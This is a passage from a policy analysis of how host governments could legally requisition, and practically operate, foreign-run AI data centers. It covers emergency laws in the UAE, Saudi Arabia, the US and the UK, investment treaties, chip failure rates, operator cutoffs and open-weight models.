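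The dispute may end in a formal split. Wingtech says the court-appointed officials running Nexperia proposed one in the autumn, under which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation. The officials deny trying to divide the company and say that Wingtech and the local managers have already separated the Chinese plants from it. But the officials are looking for investors and building up capacity elsewhere, which would make a permanent separation much easier.

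A country hosting a foreign company's AI data center would be in a position more like China's than the Netherlands'. It would have the equipment and local staff on its soil, but the head office, intellectual property and some essential supplies would be abroad. The Dongguan plant has kept operating without its head office, which suggests that a plant can do so if it makes a mature product and has experienced local managers. But the Dongguan plant still needs wafers, and European customers may hesitate to buy chips from a plant in a patent dispute with its parent company.

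### Speed, cost and retaliation

Both governments acted quickly. Ukraine moved the shares in about two days, and Karremans's order took effect before most of Nexperia's customers knew anything was wrong. Neither government had to find a crew or repair sabotaged engines. Ukraine gained more from its intervention because it could appoint managers and tell them what to build, while the Dutch minister could only forbid actions.

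Ukraine took on an obligation to pay for the shares or return them, on top of an arbitration claim that arose mostly from its actions before the war. The Dutch state bought nothing, and the largest claims so far are between Wingtech and Nexperia. Yicai Global reports that Wingtech lost 623 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after a profit of 1.5 billion yuan a year earlier, and that its revenue fell by 93 percent. Yicai Global blames the dispute, but Wingtech had also sold most of its phone and device assembly business in 2025, which must account for much of the lost revenue. Wingtech's share price fell by more than 70 percent between January and mid-November.

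China retaliated far more strongly over Nexperia than over Motor Sich. In 2021 it had asked Ukraine to respect the rights of Motor Sich's investors, but it took no known step against Ukraine comparable to the chip controls. By November 2022 Ukraine was fighting for its survival, so a threat to its trade would have been less effective than usual. China also couldn't withhold any of Motor Sich's production, since the company's main factory and its engineers were in Zaporizhzhia. Nexperia had plants in China, so China needed only to require an export licence for their chips, and this affected European car factories within weeks.

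## The legal powers a host could use over AI data centers today

The Dutch minister who intervened at Nexperia used a 1952 act written for stored goods. Most governments would likewise have to apply emergency laws to AI data centers that were written before the industry existed. Some of those laws are broad enough to cover the building, the chips and the engineers, while others cover only land, or only the order in which a company serves its customers.

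A host has jurisdiction over a data center on its territory, but if an American company operates it, the United States can also claim jurisdiction over that company. In a requisition, the host could order the company to keep the site running while Washington ordered it to stop. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of them, but those projects made up 48 percent of the total investment. The data end in 2024 and come from public reports, so the shares are rough.

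### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has one of the broadest wartime seizure powers. *Federal Law No. (11) of 2009 Concerning Martial Laws* allows the authority in charge of martial law to temporarily seize "any facility, institution, company, store, building, or movable item". A data center is a facility, and its servers are movable items. The authority could also seize the operating company, much as Ukraine did with Motor Sich.

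The same article lets the authority assign people to particular tasks for pay, so it could order engineers in the country to keep the machines running. Angary would not allow such an order. Anyone who disobeys an order under the article risks up to two years in prison and a fine of 100,000 dirhams, about $27,000. That threat would do little to compel staff who run the site remotely from another country.

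The UAE could use these powers without being at war. The president can declare martial law with the approval of the cabinet and the Supreme Council, which is made up of the rulers of the seven emirates. The grounds include signs of a coming war, and turmoil abroad that could spread to the country or seriously affect its security or economy. The decree must name the area it covers, which could be a single district. It lasts up to six months, and the government can renew it.

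Owners keep a right to "appropriate compensation", but the law sets no formula for the amount and no deadline for payment. Martial courts cannot hear civil claims, so an owner would need an ordinary court or an arbitration tribunal. The UAE's constitution also requires just compensation when the state takes private property, but it allows the government to suspend constitutional provisions under martial law. The authority may also suspend ordinary laws, including any that protect investors. The UAE repealed its separate 2018 foreign investment law in 2020.

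A second statute, the General Mobilization Law (Federal Decree-Law No. 3 of 2009), grants similar powers. Habboush reported in *If the UAE came under attack* that the state could take transport, property and factories in return for "fair compensation". The law also allows the government to freeze the financial assets of citizens of countries that its national security council names.

Civil defense law gives the government another option in an emergency short of martial law. Under the UAE government's *Federal Law No. 23 of 2006 Concerning the Civil Defense* (2006), the interior minister could temporarily take "properties, assets and vehicles" for fair compensation. The UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law of 2024 on the Reorganization of the Civil Defence Authority* (2024) has since reorganized the service, but according to Mondaq's *Understanding the new Civil Defence Authority and its regulations*,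 the authority can still use private property in emergencies and must pay for any damage. Because these laws exist to protect lives and property, they would fit using a data center for public warnings or hospital records better than using it to choose military targets.

Many foreign investors operate through free zones, which let them own companies outright and often have their own business rules. These zones offer little protection against a taking. Dubai's expropriation law applies in them, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed issues new law on expropriation of property for public use* (2022), but it covers only real estate. Mondaq's *Dubai regulates building expropriation for public benefit and related compensation* explains that compensation for a building excludes movable equipment that the owner can remove without damage. That suggests the owner would normally keep the servers.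 A government that wanted the chips would use martial law or mobilization instead.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has replaced its 2003 expropriation law. The new law covers compulsory purchase and temporary possession of real estate in the public interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Saudi Arabia’s New Expropriation Law* (2025). The Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026) reported that the law took effect on 17 January 2026, that it applies only to privately owned real estate, and that public interest includes security and military projects.

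The payment terms are unusually precise. An owner receives market value plus 20 percent when the state takes the property permanently, and market rent plus 20 percent when it takes it temporarily. But many foreign companies do not own the land under their data centers. *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (Hajjaji, 2025) notes that most developments in the region rely on long-term rights to use land. The extra 20 percent might therefore go mostly to a Saudi landlord. The law also does not set a price for the chips, which are usually the most expensive part of an AI data center.

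The government would need another power to take the chips or direct the operator. The Basic Law, which serves as the Saudi constitution, lets the king declare a state of emergency or general mobilization. It also lets him take urgent measures when a danger threatens the country's safety, its territory or its people's interests. This wording could support almost any requisition, but it does not mention compensation.

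Other provisions give owners some protection. The Basic Law allows the state to take private property only in the public interest and for fair compensation, and the investment law that took effect in 2025 gives investors a similar guarantee. An owner could rely on both when asking for payment, but neither would likely stop the taking, because national defense is an obvious public interest.

### The United States

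American presidents have no general power to seize private businesses in an emergency. After President Truman took over the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950 had included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

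Title I is the part of the act that matters most for computing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services and give them priority. The act also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. The government could therefore put its own work first on a company's chips without taking the building or the machines. It would pay as a customer, and the act protects the company from liability to other customers whose work it had to delay.

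The act has repeatedly come close to expiring, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 2026 and again to the end of September. By mid-September its expiry date had moved to December, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). The new date probably comes from a stopgap law, described in GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, whose funding provisions run until 11 December. A draft bill, H.R. 7688 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would allow these powers to be used to control the civilian market for a material for only one year, with a possible extension of 180 days.

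The clearest recent threat against an AI company involved this act. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, an ultimatum to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. Officials raised the possibility of using the act to compel the company. Anthropic refused, and the administration instead told federal agencies to stop using its products. The dispute was over an American company's terms of use, and nobody proposed requisitioning a data center, but it showed that a government may care more about access to a model than about owning the machines. In September, President Trump named the act among existing laws that could rein in dangerous AI. Phillips reports that experts warn such laws are untested against the most advanced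 models.

The Military Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the president to seize factories. If a company refuses an order for goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces, the president may "take immediate possession of any plant, mine, or other facility" and run it, though the government must pay compensation. This power covers orders for "articles or materials", so a company could argue that it doesn't apply to processing time on a chip.

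Under section 606 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606), a president who has proclaimed a state or threat of war may authorize any government department to use or control "any such facility or station and its apparatus and equipment", meaning facilities for wire communication. The act defines wire communication to include equipment and services incidental to transmission, so a data center's fiber connections and routers would probably qualify. The AI chips are harder to include, as they are under the Hague rule on news transmission. Owners receive just compensation, and an owner who disputes the sum can take 75 percent of it and sue for the rest, as under the 1917 shipping act.

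Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, the president can freeze foreign property in a declared emergency, but the owner keeps title. The president can take title only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who have "planned, authorized, aided, or engaged in" the hostilities or attack. This power could cover an enemy's buildings, chips and shares. Using it is confiscation, because the act does not provide for payment. President George W. Bush used it in March 2003 to take about $1.7 billion of Iraqi government money held in the United States.

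A friendly foreign operator has better protection. In 1917 the Fleet Corporation requisitioned a Russian company's contracts for two ships. The company claimed compensation, and in 1931 the Supreme Court held in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* that the constitutional right to just compensation extends to friendly foreigners, whether or not their own country would treat Americans equally well.

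### The United Kingdom

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is almost as broad as the Emirati martial law. Ministers can make emergency regulations that provide for "the requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)". The wording does not exclude buildings or chips. The regulations can also let officials issue directions, which could cover computing services. The regulations cannot require anyone to do military service.

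The act has tighter limits on when and for how long ministers can use this power. War counts as an emergency if it threatens serious damage to the country's security. Ministers can make regulations only if they are urgently needed because existing law is not enough, and the regulations must be proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

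A foreign owner could have a good claim to payment despite the words "with or without compensation". The regulations must be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, whose first protocol protects possessions. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a state can justify taking property without reasonable payment only in exceptional circumstances, and the owner would argue that the state should fund a war through general taxation. However, Britain can suspend some convention rights in wartime. The government might also use the prerogative that the Court of Appeal recognized in the Egyptian timber case, and would then have to pay.

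The table compares how far the main powers extend.

| Power | Building | Chips | Computing service | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE martial law | Yes | Yes | Through orders to people | "Appropriate compensation" |
| Saudi expropriation law | Yes | No | No | Market value or rent, plus 20 percent |
| US Defense Production Act, Title I | Use only | Use only | Yes | Price of the work |
| US Communications Act, section 606 | If used for wire communication | Doubtful | Doubtful | Just compensation |
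| US emergency economic powers, vesting | Enemy-linked owners only | Enemy-linked owners only | Not directly | None promised |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Yes | Yes | Through directions | With or without compensation |

### What investment treaties promise

Domestic law governs whether a host's officials may enter the building, but an investment treaty can give the foreign owner a separate claim against the state before an international tribunal. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's guide for investors, *AI Data Center Buildout*, explains that such treaties may protect loans, leases and permits as well as shares. A bank that financed the chips might therefore have its own claim, depending on the treaty's wording and the bank's nationality.

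Many treaties have a clause on war losses, which commonly requires the host to treat foreign investors at least as well as its own citizens when it compensates people for war damage. The host also has a firmer duty to provide restitution or adequate compensation if its forces or authorities requisitioned an investor's property, or if they destroyed it, unless the destruction happened in combat or was necessary in the circumstances. Because those exceptions do not apply to requisition, an owner whose data center the army took over would have a simpler claim than one whose data center burned down in a battle.

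*AAPL v. Sri Lanka*, decided in 1990, shows how hard it can be to win a claim for destruction. Asian Agricultural Products, a Hong Kong company, owned nearly half of a shrimp farm in eastern Sri Lanka. In January 1987 government forces attacked Tamil rebels in the area. The farm was wrecked and more than 20 of its workers died. The company claimed about $8 million under the treaty between Britain and Sri Lanka, which contained a war-loss clause of this kind.

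The tribunal rejected the argument that Sri Lanka was automatically liable. It also found that the company had not proved that government forces destroyed the farm, or that they did so outside combat. But it held Sri Lanka liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, such as asking the company to remove suspected rebels from its staff before the attack. The tribunal awarded $460,000 plus interest. It excluded future profits because the business was too new to have shown that it could make them, and the owner of a new data center could face the same problem.

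Few such treaties protect American companies in the Gulf. The United States has an investment treaty with Bahrain, in force since 2001, and a trade agreement with Oman, in force since 2009, that includes a chapter on investment. Both provide for compensation after requisition. The United States has agreements to discuss trade and investment with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, but no comparable treaty with any of them. No such US treaty covers the biggest projects, including Stargate UAE, Microsoft's planned $15.2 billion of investment in the UAE and the 500-megawatt site that xAI announced in Saudi Arabia.

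A company whose home country has no investment treaty with the host can sometimes gain protection by holding its investment through a subsidiary in a country that does. Britain has a treaty with the UAE, for example, and Germany and Japan have treaties with Saudi Arabia. The company has to arrange this early. In 2015 a tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's case against Australia over cigarette packaging because the company had reorganized itself to gain treaty protection when the dispute was already foreseeable. Some treaties also let a host refuse protection to a company with no real business in the country where it is registered.

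Contracts are the other main protection. Hajjaji says investors in the Gulf often choose arbitration in Abu Dhabi's or Dubai's financial free zone, where courts follow common law. When the partner is a state company or a sovereign fund, Hajjaji advises paying attention to waivers of state immunity. But a contract normally binds only those who signed it. If the army takes the site, a state-owned partner may argue that the war excused it from performing, and the government itself may never have agreed to arbitrate.

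### Security exceptions

A host might also argue that a treaty does not apply to measures it takes for its own security. The Bahrain treaty allows measures "necessary" to protect a state's essential security interests, so a tribunal can decide whether a measure was necessary. The Oman agreement allows measures the state "considers necessary". That wording leaves the judgment largely to the government, though a tribunal might still ask whether the government acted in good faith.

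Two cases about the same Indian decision show how much a treaty's wording and the judges can matter. In 2011 India cancelled a contract giving the company Devas the use of satellite capacity, partly because it wanted the radio frequencies for its armed forces. Mauritian investors brought one claim, and in 2016 a majority of the tribunal found that the security exception covered the 60 percent of the frequencies that India was reserving for military and similar uses. It held India liable only for the rest. Deutsche Telekom, another investor, brought a claim under India's treaty with Germany. In 2017 a different tribunal rejected India's security defense entirely because India had not shown that the cancellation was necessary.

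The Mauritian Devas case would help a host that took a data center for its army, because it suggests that a state could avoid paying under a treaty for the share of the computing it needed for defense. The owner would answer that a treaty clause on wartime requisition would be almost useless if military need always cancelled the duty to pay. This is a good argument for reading the exception narrowly, but the tribunal was dealing with a contract cancelled in peacetime, so it did not settle the point.

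### Digital embassies

A digital embassy is a data center, or part of one, that the host agrees to treat as subject to another state's law. It could in principle prevent a requisition rather than provide compensation afterward. Ordinary embassies have the strongest protection, because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes their premises and property "immune from search, requisition, attachment or execution". The host must respect this immunity even in armed conflict.

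Estonia obtained similar protection for a server room in Luxembourg under a treaty signed in 2017. Luxembourg agreed to treat the space as inviolable, much like an embassy. The treaty protects the Estonian government's own data and systems, such as backups of official registers, but would not cover a commercial AI company renting space in the same building.

Bahrain's 2018 decree on cloud services has a wider commercial use but offers weaker protection. It lets foreign customers keep their data in Bahraini data centers under the law of their own country. This can prevent a Bahraini court from ordering a company to hand over a customer's files, but it does not make the building or the servers immune from requisition. The government could in theory take the machines even though the data on them remained under foreign law.

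Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, proposed several kinds of hub, including one that a foreign government would use exclusively under an agreement with the kingdom. Saudi and Emirati digital embassies would let foreign governments and companies control data and systems under their own laws, but CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written before the war with Iran, describes both as proposals. For an American operator, the important clause would be one that expressly rules out requisition of the equipment, because a promise about whose data law applies would leave the martial law's power over "movable items" intact.

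### The American agreements and chip licenses

The United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership in May 2025. Hajjaji describes a framework under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The published summaries mention American companies operating data centers in Abu Dhabi, but focus on Emirati promises to keep American technology from being diverted, especially to China. They contain no promise by the UAE not to requisition the equipment. The UAE and Qatar also signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a State Department initiative on AI and supply chains, but it does not give companies the rights they would have under an investment treaty.

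Export licenses give the United States more practical control. CSIS reports that the US government approved chips for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain in late 2025 on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements. Full license terms are rarely public, but under general American export rules, a change of user or use within the same country can count as a transfer that needs permission. A host army's seizure of licensed chips could therefore breach American law even if the chips stayed in the same building.

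The law is less clear if the army only sends work to chips that the licensed company still holds. American law does not generally treat renting computing power over the internet as an export. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) explains that officials could put remote-access conditions in chip licenses but historically have not. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would expand their authority, but by May 2026 only the House had passed it. A host could exploit this gap by requisitioning computing time and leaving the hardware with its operator, which would resemble an American priority order more than the seizure of a ship.

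An export license also works only as a deterrent, because the host keeps its power under its own law to enter the site. If the host used that power, the United States could refuse further chips and forbid American companies to service the ones already there. Investors could not impose these measures themselves, since the decision would belong to the American government.

### Compensation and return

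Quinn Emanuel notes that the usual remedy in an investment case is money, not an order that the state reverse what it did. Under the Oman agreement, a tribunal may order the return of property, but its award must let the government pay damages instead. A government that still needs a data center for its defense is unlikely to obey an order to return it.

An owner's best hope of getting the equipment back may be the host's own law. The Emirati martial law permits only temporary seizure, and the Ukrainian law used for Motor Sich lets owners seek return, but neither guarantees that the equipment will still be worth having. An owner may also struggle to collect an award, because state property used for public purposes is usually immune from seizure by creditors.

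AAPL waited almost three and a half years for its award, and the Norwegian shipowners of 1917 waited more than five for payment. Such delays were frustrating for the owners of a shrimp farm and of ships that could sail for decades, but they could be worse for an AI company, whose chips could become outdated before a tribunal decided what they were worth.

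## What a host could do with an AI data center it had taken

A host government that took an AI data center might want to use the chips, keep the existing service running, or get the models stored there. Or it might only want to keep others from having those things, and controlling the building is enough for that. The other aims depend on administrator access, engineers and spare parts, and an operator in another country can withhold some of these.

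### An example site

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), reports that by December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on just over 200 megawatts. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt site would hold roughly 50,000 chips in about 700 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The report describes a site of this size as large, though no longer large enough to train the most advanced models, and estimates that it would initially earn nearly $200 million a month.

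Suppose an American company operates an AI data center abroad, and the host's army has just taken it intact and with the power on. The table lists what the army would need besides the building.

| Aim | Needed at once | Needed over the following months | Operator's power to prevent it from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the site to others | Control of the power or cooling | Nothing | None |
| Use the chips | Power, cooling, the internal network, administrator access, engineers | Spare parts, vendor software | Partial |
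| Keep the service running | All of the above, plus outside network links and the operator's models and control systems | Spare parts, vendor software, model updates | Nearly complete |
| Use the stored models | Readable weights, software to run them, working chips | Model updates | Strong if the weights are encrypted and the keys are abroad |

### Turning the site off

A host can shut a data center down without its operator's help. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large computing cluster offline. The host may not have to enter the building. UAE officials, for example, can direct the state-owned utilities, so they could cut power to a site that relied on the public grid.

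At the Carnegie estimate, the example site would lose more than $6 million in revenue each day it was offline. But the operator could probably move much of the work elsewhere, since the site has only half the capacity Abilene alone had in 2025. A host with more computing on its soil would have more leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare such a host to an oil producer and think that even a single-digit share of the world's computing supply would give a country influence if it could credibly take that share offline. The five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi would have as much capacity as fifty of the example sites.

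A government that wanted leverage would need to shut the machines down carefully so that it could turn them back on. When Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in March 2026, the fire-suppression systems went off and the water caused further damage. But an army about to lose the site to an invader might prefer to wreck it.

### Using the chips

The host would probably have the least trouble with the electricity and cooling, because local companies often build and maintain these systems. It would have a strong reason to leave the chips where they were, because few other buildings could power and cool 700 GB200 racks. A full rack draws more than 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, according to *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, a set of industry research notes. Older chips sold as separate units are easier to move, and smugglers can carry them.

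The host would also need administrator access, meaning the accounts and digital keys that let someone install software and assign work. Without it, the host could not use the machines even if its army controlled the site. It might persuade or order local staff to help, or try to set the machines up again with its own software. Its success would depend on who held the access rights and what protections the owner had built in.

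Once the host had control, it would need people who could keep a very large cluster working. Hoffman and Smith, two Nvidia engineers, point out in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026) that with more than 10,000 chips, even a 0.01 percent failure rate means a failure every day. The same rate would mean about five failures a day at the example site.

Much of the skill in running an AI data center goes into software that finds faulty machines and moves their work elsewhere. *SIGMA* (2025) describes such software on a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips. The cluster's engineers raised the share of hardware failures that the software handled without human help from 43 percent in March 2025 to 98 percent in July. A host could skip most of this effort if it took over the operator's software in working order.

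Some faults are also much harder to find than a dead chip. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 interruptions at Meta that involved numerical errors, including some in which machines produced wrong results without any warning. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. Some of Meta's storage drives also stopped accepting data because of a bug in their firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. The manufacturer normally has to fix a bug like that, and it might refuse to help a government that had seized the drives.

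### A year without spares

The host would slowly lose chips if it could not buy replacements. No large operator has published how many of its AI chips fail permanently each year, so any estimate has to start from data on interrupted work. The best-known figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. That is 419 ÷ 16,384 ÷ 54 × 365 = 0.173 interruptions per chip per year, or about 17 a year for every 100 chips.

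Many interruptions leave the chips usable. *Leto* (2026) cites one study in which restarting the work fixed 73 percent of failures, and figures from the Chinese company ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed only 22.7 percent. The remaining 27 to 77 percent needed something more. If each of those failures permanently disabled one chip, the site would lose between 4.7 and 13.4 percent of its chips in a year.

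The higher figure is probably too high, because some of those failures were software faults or needed only a reset. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an online compilation of published data, puts permanent losses at 2.5 to 6 percent a year. But according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of the failures required repair by the vendor. The last two rows of the table assume that nobody repaired any of these failures.

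| Assumption | Calculation | Chips left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 rate, 27 percent of failures permanent | 50,000 × (1 − 0.047) | About 47,700 |
| Llama 3 rate, 77 percent of failures permanent | 50,000 × (1 − 0.134) | About 43,300 |
| IBM's lower rate, no repairs | 50,000 × 0.98¹² | About 39,200 |
| IBM's higher rate, no repairs | 50,000 × 0.95¹² | About 27,000 |

Rack design could increase or reduce the losses. GB200 chips sit four to a tray, and a fault in one may disable the whole tray. If every failure in the first row disabled a tray, about 41,300 chips would be left instead of 47,700. But Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors* reports that Nvidia recommends running 64 of the 72 chips in a rack and keeping eight as spares. The example site would then start with about 5,600 spares, enough for more than two years at the lowest of these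 failure rates.

Technicians could also take parts from dead trays to repair others, as airline mechanics can with parked planes. They could not repair the chips the way welders patched the German liners' engines in 1917, because the manufacturer bonds each processor to its memory and nobody can separate the two in the field.

A host with competent technicians would probably still have more than three-quarters of its chips working after a year. This estimate is rough because the failure data come from older chips and from operators with expert staff and vendor support. But it suggests that a lack of spares would do little to stop a host during a short war. Losing access to the machines on the first day would matter much more.

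The failures would make it much harder for the host to train a new model of its own than to run existing ones. To train a large model, thousands of chips usually have to work in step, and one failure stops them all. At the Llama 3 rate, a job using all 50,000 chips would stop about once an hour. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips using the usual method would spend 10 of every 18 minutes recovering, and they had to design a new method to get useful work out of it 80 percent of the time. When the site runs a finished model, it can hold many separate copies, so a broken chip interrupts only one of them.

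### Keeping the service running

A host might prefer to keep the data center running as before but have the operator put government work first. The host would then have the operator's best models and engineers from the start, and its own hospitals and banks would not lose a service they relied on. But this arrangement depends more than any other on the operator's cooperation.

Customers of an AI service depend on systems that check their accounts, direct their requests to an available machine, and watch for faults and misuse. Some of these systems, and many of the people who run them, may be in other countries, where the host's emergency powers do not apply. A country can therefore lose access to the service even when the machines are on its own territory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a country relying on foreign providers might find its access "throttled or cut when it is needed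 most."

The operator can revoke credentials from abroad, so that staff accounts at the site stop working and the operator's central systems no longer accept the site's machines. It can restore the credentials later if the two sides reach an agreement.

The operator can also withdraw its models by deleting the local copies or refusing to load them again after a restart. It loses little by doing so, because it has other copies. If the stored files are encrypted, it can make them permanently unreadable by erasing the keys. An operator would hesitate to erase the keys to customers' data, since the site might hold the only copy of a company's records or a ministry's files.

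The slowest measure is to stop updates. The machines would keep running, as Russia's leased airliners kept flying without their makers' support, but nobody would fix newly discovered faults or security holes. This could be dangerous for a country at war, because its enemies would be looking for a way into its military systems.

Most of these measures require a working connection to the site, unless the operator has prepared for losing it, for instance by setting up access rights that expire if no one abroad renews them. Unlike the German crews of 1917, a data center's operator can act remotely, but without preparation it may have only hours to do so.

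An operator might also decide not to cut off the site, because doing so would hurt its other customers there and could expose its local employees to punishment. If the host was an American ally, Washington might want the service to continue. If Washington instead imposed sanctions, the operator might have to leave.

### The models stored there

The example site would hold the weights of any model it ran for customers. It is less certain that it would hold a company's most advanced work. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States keep the most advanced training at home and with its closest allies, and provide less powerful computing to other partners. A company that followed this advice would have less to lose abroad, but serving customers from the site would still require keeping its commercial models there.

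If a model's weights are encrypted and the key is in another country, a host that takes the storage drives can't read the weights. They are harder to protect while the model is running, because the chips have to work with them in readable form. The operator then has to rely on security features in the hardware to keep people at the site from copying the weights.

Those features may not be strong enough against a government. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study based partly on interviews with 21 security experts, concludes that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against some of the methods states could use to recover encryption keys. It also notes that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers. The size of the weights gives some protection against secret theft, since nobody can memorize terabytes of data or quickly slip away with them. But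 size is much less of an obstacle to a host that controls the building and is willing to take the weights openly.

A host that got readable weights would have only the version on site when it took the data center, without the developer's later improvements. Encryption protects only the files, so it would not stop the host from using the chips for something else.

### Tracking chips and switching them off

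Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool can help show where the company's chips are. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centers. On 30 November 2026, it began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays.

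Location-tracking software would be of limited use against requisition. It can help catch smugglers because smuggled chips turn up in the wrong place, but the chips at the example site would still be at their approved address. If the host removed the software, the reports would stop, though by then the owner would already know about the seizure. Tracking would become more useful if the host later moved the chips or sold them to another country.

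Published descriptions of Fleet Intelligence cover monitoring and do not mention a way to turn chips off. In 2025 Nvidia denied that its chips had any kill switch. An operator can still shut down its own software or withhold a key, but neither step destroys the chips' ability to calculate.

Congress is considering a requirement to track advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from Bill Huizenga's office. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on these chips. Chips could meet the requirement by answering signals that reveal their location, but periodic inspections would also qualify.

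The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." But Nvidia, a member, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). By July, Senate leaders planned to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip measures for the defense bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but the measures were not yet law.

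Even if the act passes, it would do little to help the owner of the example site. The quoted text requires a way to verify whether chips have been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern," but not a way to disable them. A friendly host that used the chips on site would probably not count as such a destination.

### Open-weight models

A host that could not read the stored models could download others. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to use, so the host would not have to steal a model to run on the chips it had taken. The best of these models at the end of 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives instructions for running it with freely available software.

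The model is far too large for an ordinary computer. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes in full and 1.4 terabytes compressed. But a single GB200 rack has about 13 terabytes of fast memory on its chips, so the example site could run hundreds of copies at once, even after a year at the worst failure rate in the table.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compared Kimi with the best publicly available closed models, which run only on their developers' terms. On 3 December 2026, Kimi scored 337 on an index that combines several tests, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Both measures leave out unreleased models,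 so the gap to the most advanced systems is probably larger.

An average can also hide weaknesses that matter to a particular user. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working software exploits before releasing it. A military that wanted help with hacking might therefore find the model more than three months behind, but it might hardly notice the gap when translating intercepted messages or sorting reports.

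Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that hosting a data center does not automatically give a country control of the models trained there, and that a locally run model will fall behind without its provider. Both points hold for closed models. If the current gap lasted, a copy of the best public model that received no updates after the seizure would lose its lead over freely available models in three or four months. The stored weights are therefore probably worth less to a host than they first appear, unless they include an unreleased model.

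The argument is weaker for open-weight models. A host would control its own copy and could replace it whenever a developer published a better model. It would still depend on foreign developers for new models, and Moonshot or its competitors could stop publishing them, but they could not take back what the host had already downloaded. A host reluctant to rely on a Chinese model could use the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka places about six months behind the best closed models.

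Open-weight models therefore make seized chips much more useful than they would be if developers had kept control of every good model. But a government can also run these models on chips it already owns or rents. A host with enough computing power of its own would gain only extra capacity from seizing the example site, and would have to find engineers to run it.

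## Why a host would or would not seize, and what Gulf states did in the 2026 war with Iran

A host government that seized an American AI data center could probably keep most of the chips working for a year and run open-weight models on them. Whether it would want to seize one depends on how badly it needs the computing power and what it would lose by angering the operator and the operator's government. The 2026 war with Iran gives some evidence, because Iran attacked Gulf states while American companies were running data centers there.

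### A bargain that weakens with time

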